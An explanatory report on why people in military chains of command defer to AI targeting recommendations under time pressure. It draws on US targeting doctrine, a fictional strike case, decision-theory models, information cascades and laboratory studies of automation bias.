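# Human deference to AI recommendations in time-pressured chains of command

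## How an AI recommendation passes through a chain of command

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose targets, warn of attacks and suggest courses of action. An AI decision-support system analyses data and gives a person such recommendations but does not act on them. That person usually works in a chain of command, where orders pass down the ranks and reports and requests for approval pass up, so several people may handle one recommendation before anyone fires. They often have only minutes to decide. Deference means acting on a recommendation without examining the grounds for it. The evidence on deference in this setting comes from psychology, accident inquiries, law, ethics and reports of recent wars.

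*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists some of the wars in which militaries have used AI decision-support systems. Israel has used them in Gaza, Ukraine has used them against Russia, and the United States reportedly relied on one, the Maven Smart System, to speed up its targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep targeting decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

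### Recommending and firing

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the work of decision-support systems into describing, predicting and recommending. A system describes when it flags the tanks in a satellite image, predicts when it forecasts where those tanks will go, and recommends when it proposes which of them to attack first and with what. Products vary greatly in breadth. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, mention both a tool that only works out what ground is visible from a given point and chat programs that vendors advertise for almost any staff task. Testers can check the narrow tool much more thoroughly than the chat programs. Predictions differ in the same way, because the impact point of a ballistic missile follows from physics, while an enemy commander's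 next move does not.

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the exact boundary is still disputed, even inside the Pentagon. According to Blanchard and Bruun, autonomous weapons differ from decision-support systems mainly in how their errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may kill people on the bus at once, while the same mistake by a decision-support system harms no one until a person acts on it.

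US policy on autonomous weapons leaves out decision-support systems largely because it presumes that the person who approves their recommendations is an effective safeguard. That presumption may be wrong. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) warns that the person who must authorise each use of force, usually called a "human in the loop", can give the process an appearance of control without affecting the decision. If that person reflexively approves every proposal, a decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon mainly by a short delay.

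### One nomination, from sensor to bomb

A target nomination is a proposal, from a person or a machine, to approve something for attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the US procedure for handling nominations in six phases. The commander sets objectives. Staff then develop and prioritise targets, and match weapons to them. The commander approves a list and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and staff assess the results. When staff know of a target well in advance, they can take it through all six phases in order, which the doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours, and compresses the work into a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

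The case below is fictional. Its order follows the US doctrine and a worked example by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

At two in the morning, a drone films six vehicles and a group of men at a walled farm on the edge of a town. Eleven hours earlier, an intercept station had placed an enemy staff radio within 400 metres of the farm. Two residents have posted about soldiers on the road. The AI system combines these records, compares them with the pattern of earlier command posts, and ranks the farm fourth on a list of sixty candidates. It labels the farm a "probable command post" with 87 per cent confidence and estimates two to five civilian casualties.

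The weak point is the age of the intercept, because a staff radio can travel a long way in eleven hours. The men and vehicles could also be at the farm for a wake. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that a system for spotting temporary command centres may mistake peaceful gatherings for enemy activity if its training data reflect local customs poorly.

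**The analyst** has the ranked list, the scores and a link to the sources behind each entry. She plays the drone video. She could also check the time on the intercept record, but she has fifty-nine other entries to review. She cannot find out from her screen how much the radio fix contributed to the 87 per cent, whether that figure came from tests in similar terrain, or which sites the software left off the list. She selects the farm to indicate that it deserves more work, but the next person takes her selection to mean that an analyst has confirmed a command post.

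**The targeting officer** receives a file with a description, coordinates, two still images, the score and the casualty estimate. He checks the no-strike list, which records places that law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals and schools. The farm is not on it, which means only that nobody has registered the farm as protected. The list doesn't cover who is inside tonight. He picks a weapon and has the casualty estimate redone for it. He does not know that the analyst spent ninety seconds on the entry, and the raw intercept is not in his file. He could ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means re-examining what it is. Vetting is optional under the doctrine, and the Joint Chiefs advise against requiring it for every target because that would overload the agencies and take attention away from the riskiest cases. He forwards the nomination without requesting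 it. To the lawyer, a complete file suggests that the identification is settled.

**The legal adviser** asks whether a command post is a lawful target (it is), whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether a different weapon or hour would reduce it. She works from the description and the estimate, so she can only advise that the strike is lawful if the target is a command post. She cannot independently check whether it is one. Under the doctrine, her role is to advise, but the condition can easily be lost as her advice moves up the chain, and the commander hears that legal has cleared the target.

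The commander sees a line on a slide, a map and the casualty estimate, and three staff members appear to agree. The slide doesn't show that all three relied on the same software output to identify the building. The Joint Chiefs do not allow him to decide by the numbers alone, and they say he would still bear the risk of the strike even with a vetting response. While he is considering the strike, the drone operator reports that engines are running at the farm.

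The nomination now becomes dynamic, and the software produces new options using only aircraft already overhead. The one suitable aircraft carries a larger bomb, which raises the casualty estimate to between four and nine. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, the officer, the lawyer and the commander confer at this point, weighing the chance that the target escapes against the added harm to civilians. This question is difficult and can absorb everyone's attention. The doctrine calls for positive identification before an attack, but here the live picture of vehicles at the farm is accepted as identification. Nobody rechecks the radio fix before the commander approves the attack.

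**The executor** carries out the approved action, and in this case is a pilot. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on interviews with more than fifty practitioners to describe what pilots know at this stage. For a planned strike, the pilot typically gets a description of the target, its coordinates, a collateral damage estimate, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather. For a dynamic strike, the briefing arrives in flight and contains only what the pilot needs to hit the target, sometimes without the type of target or the context. Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot on a planned mission with satellite-guided bombs, in cloud and heavy rain. The pilot flies to the release area, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never sees the target, gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law, but trusts that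 superiors have done so.

Ekelhof concludes that it is a mistake to look for human control at the moment of release, because armed forces spread control over many people and many earlier decisions. This seems right as a description, and it means that the pilot's trust is only as justified as the checking that came before it. The number of approvals is a poor measure of that checking. Suppose the farm really is holding a wake, and that the analyst, the targeting officer and the commander would each have an even chance of noticing this if they examined the evidence afresh. If all three examine it separately, they all miss the error one time in eight. If the second and third reviewers rely on the first approval instead, the error gets through one time in two, with the same three approvals on record.

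The staff can't rely on learning the truth after the strike either. Ekelhof notes that when access to the area is limited, damage assessment often establishes only whether the bomb hit. The bomb did hit the farm, so the staff may record the nomination as a success and never learn who was there.

### Where the time pressure comes from

In the story the running engines force the pace, but time pressure in a headquarters has four different sources.

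An incoming threat is the clearest example of a deadline set from outside. Once a missile is in the air, the crew has seconds or minutes before it lands, and doing nothing may kill them. A target that is about to move also sets a deadline. Under US doctrine, staff estimate its "window of vulnerability", the period in which they can still strike it. If they wait too long, the target gets away, and they may not find it again.

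Headquarters sets the tempo, and a commander or campaign plan may call for a certain number of strikes a day, either as an explicit quota or as a general expectation of speed. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that US forces, using AI, struck 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. The average doesn't show how much time any one person had, since many teams work in parallel and staff may have prepared some of the targets long before, but it does show roughly how fast the system as a whole had to approve targets.

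The last source of time pressure is the queue of material waiting for review. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff left much of the information they collected unused because they had too few analysts. Software relieves that shortage at one stage but can recreate it at the next, because somebody has to read the output. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) lists the risk that the volume of data may overwhelm human oversight. An analyst with sixty entries to review in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each. If a new system doubles the number of entries, she has four minutes for each, even without any enemy action or an order to hurry.

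Only the incoming threat and the moving target create time pressure that comes from the enemy or the situation. A headquarters can reduce the rest by lowering its tempo, shortening the target list or adding analysts. Commanders often have good reason to set a high tempo, for instance to hit launchers before the enemy can use them, but that urgency does not extend to a warehouse further down the same list. The difference also matters legally. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a party which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

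In practice, the sources combine. If the queue had been shorter, the analyst might have examined the farm for ten minutes instead of ninety seconds, and asked about the radio while the vehicles were still parked.

### Deference and the errors around it

Deference is a way of treating advice, regardless of whether the advice is good. The targeting officer deferred when he took the label "command post" as given, and he would have deferred just as much if the label had been correct.

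Automation bias is a tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. An analyst shows this bias by accepting an eleven-hour-old radio fix as part of an 87 per cent score when they would reject the same fix from a colleague. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that the bias can cause. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as bombing the wake. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a radar operator watches a fast contact close on the ship and does nothing because the alarm has not sounded.

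Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is as good as one's own judgment or better. An air-defence officer may lose the ship if she ignores a warning system with a better record than her own because it raised a false alarm last week. Kahn and colleagues observe that discussion of military AI focuses more on automation bias, and they argue that aversion can do equal harm. They also point out that the two are not simply opposite ends of one scale, since a person free of automation bias need not be averse to machines.

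A force should want its people to have calibrated reliance, which means following advice as often as its actual accuracy in the situation justifies. If tests show that a system identifies vehicles correctly 98% of the time in open desert by day and 70% of the time in a town at night, a calibrated user mostly accepts its identifications in the desert and looks for other evidence in the town.

Deferring to an AI recommendation can be the better choice when checking it can't bring in new information in the time available. Suppose a ship's warning system classifies 97 of every 100 contacts correctly, and an officer has thirty seconds per contact and only the same radar data to look at. If she overrules the system ten times in 100 and is right twice, she corrects two of its three errors but adds eight of her own. The ship ends up with nine wrong classifications, compared with three if she had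 always deferred. Now suppose she can get new information by hailing the aircraft on a radio. If she overrules the same system four times and is right three times, only one error remains.

Counting errors leaves out how much harm each one does. Shooting down an airliner and failing to stop a missile each count as one error, and a captain may reasonably accept more errors of one kind to avoid the other. Calibration also requires knowing how accurate the system is in current conditions, and Probasco and colleagues stress that accuracy can fall when those conditions differs from the ones in the training data, sometimes without the operator being able to tell. The analyst at least had access to the sources, while the pilot over the farm may not even have known that a machine made the nomination.

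## Theory: why people accept advice without checking it

### When a check pays

Accepting advice without checking it can be reasonable. A check takes time, may miss the error, and may lead someone to throw out good advice. It pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the loss it can be expected to cause plus the cost of the delay:

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + C

- p is the chance that the advice is wrong.
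- d is the chance that a check finds the error, if there is one.
- L is the loss from acting on wrong advice.
- f is the chance that a check wrongly rejects good advice.
- M is the loss from rejecting good advice.
- C is the cost of the delay.

Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time, and acting on an error does 100 units of harm. A check finds 60% of the errors but also wrongly rejects 1% of good advice, which does 20 units of harm each time. On average, checking then prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 units of harm and causes 0.98 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.196 units through wrong rejections. If the delay adds 0.5 units, checking causes about 0.7 units in total, which is less than it prevents, so the person should check. If the delay adds 2 units, the total is about 2.2, and the person should accept the advice without checking.

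This is an ordinary expected-value calculation. The hard part is choosing the inputs, because someone has to put dead civilians, escaped launchers and lost minutes on one scale. A deadline raises C, and it lowers d because a rushed check finds fewer errors. Even people who reason perfectly should therefore check less when time is short, and experimenters can set time limits to see whether real people do the same.

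For a missile warning, M may be as large as L, because ignoring a correct warning can mean losing the ship. If M is 100 and a hurried officer wrongly rejects 5% of correct warnings, those rejections add an average loss of 4.9 units, while checking prevents a loss of only 1.2. Checking would then do net harm even if it took no time. Algorithm aversion raises f, the rate at which people wrongly reject correct advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that some users hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate than people are.

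*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a military case where deference is official procedure. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a US aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must still monitor the launch closely. The Navy can decide in advance that pilots should defer because engineers can measure the computer's performance and catapult launches are all much alike, whereas target nominations vary far more.

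The person receiving a nomination rarely knows the error rate p, which can vary widely. For the vehicle-identification system, it ranged from 2% in open desert to 30% in a town at night. If the delay causes a loss of 2 units and the other values stay the same, checking does more harm than good in the desert. In the town, it prevents a loss of 18 units and causes a loss of about 2.1. Checking is worthwhile when p is above about 3.7%, so the user only needs to know whether p is above or below that.

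People learn slowly from experience how often an AI's advice is wrong. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates users who learn whether an answer was right only if they verify it. When they accept an answer unverified, they form a vaguer and more favourable impression of the system. Targeting staff can face the same problem if damage assessment shows only that the bomb hit. Even regular checking may mislead them. Suppose the true error rate is 4%, just high enough to make checking worthwhile. An analyst who checks fifty recommendations, with a 60% chance of spotting each error, still has a 30% chance of finding none.

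It also matters who bears each loss. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a related rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A person who weighs rewards, penalties and effort will accept if

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − effort / stakes

where P is the chance of being right and the stakes are the reward for a correct answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Take an analyst who would be right 90% of the time, with an effort cost of 1 and stakes of 10. She accepts any system that is right at least 80% of the time, including one that is worse than she is. With stakes of 100 her threshold rises to 89%. Holstein and colleagues point out that this kind of overreliance requires neither irrationality nor ignorance. In targeting, the analyst pays for a check with her own time, while the people at the farm bear most of the loss from a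 mistake. She will check less than she should unless something makes their loss count in her decision.

### Attention, past success and offloading

People often skip a check without considering whether to do it, because their attention is elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems and explained the findings mainly in terms of attention. In this research, complacency means monitoring a machine too little. It occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

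In their model, when a machine performs reliably, the operator comes to trust it and shifts her attention to work it does not do. She looks at the raw data less often, or looks without taking it in. As long as the machine is right, this does her no harm and frees time for other work, so the habit grows. She also has fewer chances to notice an error, so the machine seems more reliable than it is. When the machine does fail, she may make an error of commission or omission. If she notices the failure, she trusts the machine less, sometimes too little.

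The experiments in the review support the link between workload and poor monitoring. The model also predicts that people are less likely to catch an error after a long run of success. Testing this in a headquarters would require planting errors after error-free periods of different lengths.

Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a review that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a medical scan. They distinguish two explanations in the research. People may save effort by using the machine's answer instead of looking at the evidence, or they may look at the evidence but trust the machine more than it deserves.

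The farm nomination could go wrong in two ways. An analyst might save effort by forwarding it without opening the intercept record, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. Or she might open the record, see that the radio fix is eleven hours old, and forward the farm anyway because the software is usually right, which they call strong automation bias. Only the analyst who left the record closed has deferred. More time might help her, but it would do little for the analyst who read the record and discounted it.

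Which explanation matters more seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to reach. Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-workers. When contrary information was easy to see, people's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. When finding the information took effort, that belief mattered less and vigilance mattered more. In the farm case, the intercept was a few clicks away for the analyst and missing from everyone else's file, so effort is the likelier explanation for most people in that chain. This is an inference from civilian experiments, not a finding about targeting staff.

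Jovchevski and colleagues also count an error as bias only if there was contrary evidence the person could have consulted, and they exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. This restriction is useful because, if a headquarters gives an analyst four minutes for work that takes twenty, calling her errors automation bias blames her for a staffing decision. People may also over-rely on a system because they want to avoid responsibility for a decision, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) mentions.

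Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, often intentionally and usefully. Kahn traces it from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate when to release, to guidance kits that need only a set of coordinates. In principle, this frees people to think about harder questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. It becomes a problem when the tool also takes over part of the harder question. The label "probable command post", for example, does much to determine whether people drop a bomb, whereas a bombsight only calculates where it will fall.

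Offloading can also make later checks less worthwhile. Jovchevski and colleagues say it is widely recognised that over-relying on automation erodes skill in the long term. In the first example, where the delay caused a loss of 0.5 units, the check was worthwhile because it found 60% of errors. If the analyst gets out of practice and finds only 30%, the check prevents a loss of 0.6 units but causes a loss of about 0.7, so she should stop checking. Each of her decisions can be reasonable at the time even though she ends up unable to catch the system's mistakes. Only long-term measurement can show how fast analysts lose this skill.

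### What a chain of command adds

The causes described so far could affect a person working alone, but in a chain of command each person also knows that others will review, or have already reviewed, the same recommendation.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. It can come partly from calculation. Suppose that two people will review a nomination after the analyst, and that each catches half of the errors that reach them. Only a quarter of the errors she misses will then do any harm, so L falls from 100 to 25 for her. In the earlier example, the benefit of her check drops from 1.2 to 0.3 units, which is less than the 0.5 lost to the delay. The people above her can reason similarly that earlier reviewers should already have removed most of the errors. If they all reason this way, nobody checks, because each person is relying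 on the others to do it.

This follows from the assumptions. People may also feel less responsible when they share a decision, and check less as a result, but that is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence, including from experiments on obedience.

An information cascade can mislead a chain even if everyone in it is trying to be right. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates the problem with a hundred people choosing between two restaurants. Before the tips, restaurant A is slightly favoured, but ninety-nine of the hundred then get a private tip that B is better. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first. The second person sees this, reckons that the first person's tip cancels out her own, and chooses A because it was the slight favourite. The third person can't infer her tip from her choice, so he and everyone after him are in the same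 position as she was, and all one hundred eat at A.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how often such chains settle on the wrong answer. In its model, people decide one after another, and each has some private evidence and sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. A cascade starts when someone does best by ignoring their own evidence, which can happen as early as the third person. If each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, a long chain settles on the right answer about 81% of the time, only slightly better than one person alone. Eleven people who pooled equally good evidence and went with the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

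An AI recommendation makes this worse because it usually comes first and people may regard it as the most accurate opinion available. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, everyone follows the first decision if the best-informed person makes it. Suppose that software is right 90% of the time and labels a farm a command post. The analyst, the targeting officer and the commander each have separate evidence that is right 75% of the time, and all of it suggests that the gathering there is a wake. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the analyst combines the label with her own evidence and finds a 75% chance that the farm is a command post. She approves the label if it is more likely than not to be right, so she approves it. The officer can't tell from her approval that her evidence pointed to a wake, so the officer makes the same calculation and approves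 the label too, as does the commander. If they had combined all their evidence with the label, they would have found only a 25% chance that the farm was a command post.

In this theory, people can avoid the problem by passing on evidence as well as decisions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who see only earlier actions with people who also see the evidence behind them. Those who see the evidence eventually settle on the right answer. Either case can occur in a chain of command, because an officer who receives only a decision can phone the analyst and ask what she saw. The model in which people see only actions applies best when deadlines or file formats reduce her message to an approval.

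Real chains of command differ from the model in other ways. The legal adviser in the farm case had no separate evidence to suppress, because nobody had gathered the missing evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people are more likely to follow others when private evidence is hard to get.

Cascades are also fragile in theory, because they rest on the evidence of only the first few people. New public information can break one even if it is weaker than any one person's private evidence. A line on the commander's slide giving the age of the radio fix might have done so. Rank may make cascades harder to break in real chains of command, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that people enforce through sanctions, which grows stronger as more people join in. A captain who doubts a target that a colonel has approved may face both a cascade and the threat of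 sanctions.

There is evidence for cascades outside the armed forces. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information. To show a cascade in a headquarters, researchers would need to record what each officer believed before seeing the earlier approvals, because honest agreement can produce the same approvals.

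Colleagues of equal rank may also influence one another. In Biswas's simulation, users are more inclined to accept AI answers unchecked when they see others do so. As this influence rises from zero to its maximum, the share of decisions in which users verify the AI's answer falls from 29% to 0.2%. When simulated users only learn from each other's results, their levels of trust converge but overreliance does not rise overall. The drop in checking therefore comes from users copying others' behaviour, a tendency Biswas built into the model as an assumption. The simulation shows that this tendency, if strong enough, would nearly end checking, but its strength among real analysts is unknown.

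Uncertainty can also disappear as a report moves up. An approval is a yes or a no, so an analyst who is 60% sure and one who is 95% sure may send the officer the same nomination. Summaries can drop conditions too, as happened with the legal adviser's advice on the farm. Suppose the case for the farm rests on three claims: the radio belonged to a headquarters, it is still at the farm, and the men in the video are its staff. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is only a 73% chance that all three are true. If the staff reports each claim as a fact, the commander can end up more certain than anyone below him was. Researchers could study how often military reports lose their caveats by asking people at each rank how confident they are about the same target.

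### Three reviewers

Together, these mechanisms can make additional reviews much less effective. If a system's advice is wrong 10% of the time and three reviewers each independently catch half of the errors that reach them, 1.25% of all recommendations are wrong and still get through (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the second and third reviewers instead trust the first and each catch only a tenth of the errors that reach them, the share rises to 4.05% (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9). The first reviewer alone would let 5% through, so the other two lower the share by less than one percentage point.

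Careful reviewers do no better if they share a blind spot. If only half of the errors are visible on the screen, three conscientious people looking at it will all catch the same half, leaving an error rate of 5%. That is worse than the chain with two inattentive reviewers, who caught few errors but did so independently.

Adding reviewers also creates more chances to reject good advice. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 1% of the good advice that reaches them, the chain loses about 3% of it. At 10% each, the loss rises to about 27%, which could be disastrous for missile warnings.

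Whether the third reviewer should check depends on what share of the errors the earlier reviewers caught. If a check finds half of the errors, the delay counts as a loss of 2, and the other values are as in the first example, checking is worthwhile when more than about 4.4% of the nominations reaching a reviewer are wrong. Suppose the two earlier reviewers rejected no correct nominations. If each caught half of the errors, about 2.7% of the nominations reaching the third reviewer are wrong, and he should approve them without checking. If the first caught half but the second only a tenth, about 4.8% are wrong, and he should check.

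These percentages are calculated from invented catch rates. To measure real catch rates, researchers would have to plant known errors in nominations and count how many each reviewer catches, both when the reviewer can see the earlier approvals and when they can't.

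## Laboratory experiments on advice taken under time limits

Researchers have long planted errors in automated advice to see how often people catch them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a usually reliable computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. These students made omission errors, missing events that the computer failed to announce. They also made commission errors, following wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. Students without the computer did better on the monitoring part of the task.

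That experiment compared people with and without an aid, so it can't show what a deadline adds. Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, argued that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time-critical work can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in air traffic control and military command because of the risks and the complexity of the systems, and because no decision aid there can be perfectly reliable. Several experiments have since tested the claim about time by giving people the same task with a longer or shorter limit. Most found that people rely on the aid more when hurried. The results differ on whether this makes decisions worse, and one study is often cited as evidence of the opposite effect.

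### Drones and missile plans

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

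Accepting advice more readily under time pressure can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the aid is right. Suppose people with plenty of time accept 90% of an aid's correct yes-or-no answers and reject half of its wrong ones, while hurried people accept 98% of the correct answers and reject only a fifth of the wrong ones. If the aid is right 90% of the time, unhurried people get 86 answers in 100 right and hurried people get 90. If the aid is right 60% of the time, unhurried people get 74 right and hurried people get 67.

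Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, report that people in the earlier drone experiments often ignored a highly reliable aid when they had enough time, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and did as well as it or better. When Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, complying under time pressure helped less with easy targets.

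People who get used to following an aid under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure is gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students used an aid that was right 95% of the time in two sessions. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid. This did them no harm because the aid was so accurate. But an analyst who forms the same habit while working in open desert might keep it when she works on a town at night, where her system is wrong far more often.

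Another experiment with simulated uninhabited vehicles had a less encouraging result. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to choose a vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. People used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload when they had 12 seconds per decision instead of 25.

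*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues including Cummings, used the task closest to a military headquarters. Sixteen people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched Tomahawk missiles to missions, either by hand or by calling up a computer solution that was always valid but usually not the best available. They had five minutes in the relaxed version. In the pressured version, new orders reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. Time pressure doubled the odds of calling on the computer more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42) but had no detectable effect on the quality of the plans.

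People can call up a solution without deferring to it. The participant who did best under pressure trusted the algorithm and took its plan, but then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. Others refused to use an algorithm they did not know. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had felt under too much pressure to think of it.

### The luggage experiments

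The main contrary evidence comes from *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020). In its two experiments, people inspected X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a poor one. In the first experiment, the aid gave advice before people inspected the image, and time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure harmed only the performance of people working alone. Neither experiment found the benefit that Rice and colleagues had reported, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

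Later papers describe this study in opposite ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that people rely on automation less when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case of people agreeing with many incorrect recommendations. The published abstract supports neither reading, because it describes performance, which can fall when people accept more wrong advice or reject more good advice. The study clearly conflicts with Rice and colleagues only on whether time pressure can improve the results of a person with a good aid.

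Two further studies from the same laboratory tracked how much of an image people inspected by making them uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half of the trials, the novices also had an aid that was right 85% of the time. Those with less time uncovered less of the bags that held no weapon and detected weapons less well. The aid lowered performance overall because it was only moderately reliable.

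Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made unaided people worse at the task. It did not affect the performance of people with a highly reliable aid, although they still did worse than the aid alone. People searched less when hurried, and also when they had the aid, which suggests that they were following it without a thorough check and comes close to a direct observation of deference.

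### Faces and tumour cells

In two recent experiments, people gave their own answer first and then saw the machine's, so the researchers could tell who changed their mind.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recruited 129 members of the public online. Participants saw pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of two-second trials and 14.8% of ten-second trials. The system improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds.

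Hurried people may have relied on the system more without trusting it more. As Hua and colleagues note, people who saw the faces only briefly made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people deferred to the system in about half of those disagreements, whether they had seen the faces for two seconds or ten. Much of the extra reliance may have been a sensible response to knowing less.

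Hua and colleagues had also expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors. After people saw a wrong verdict, their accuracy fell by 44% relative to their first answers in the two-second trials and by 31% in the ten-second trials. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Relying too little on the system was the larger problem. In the two-second trials, people finished with 77.6% of answers right, and they would have avoided about two-thirds of their mistakes by deferring every time.

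Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most with over fifteen years' experience, using a working AI model. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. On average, the experts were therefore more accurate with both the AI and the countdown than with neither.

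The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and then switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, with 19 cases in 280 both with and without the countdown. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI could have misled an expert. However, some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second look without any AI, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided.

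The countdown did increase the weight experts gave to the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Suppose an expert thinks an image contains 20% tumour cells and the AI estimates 40%. A weight of 0.48 moves the expert to 29.6%, and a weight of 0.54 to 30.8%. Both answers cross the 25% threshold, so the extra weight makes the error slightly larger but doesn't add another error. In the cases of automation bias, the experts' final answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Each group had nineteen such cases, and they varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

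Researchers disagree about how well established the effect of time pressure on reliance is. Rosbach and colleagues call earlier findings mixed, while *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance on AI, treats it as robustly established that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. Its experiment gives people either one or four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they like, with 20 people in each condition. Higher scores in the one-hour group would support the measure. This test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so its results can't be independent evidence for that effect.

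### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Rice and colleagues measured dependence and performance, Boussemart and colleagues counted requests for help, and Rosbach and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to advice and the errors it caused. A deadline can increase dependence, requests for help and the weight given to advice without increasing the errors that advice causes. It can also improve performance while people check less, as the letter-search experiments suggest.

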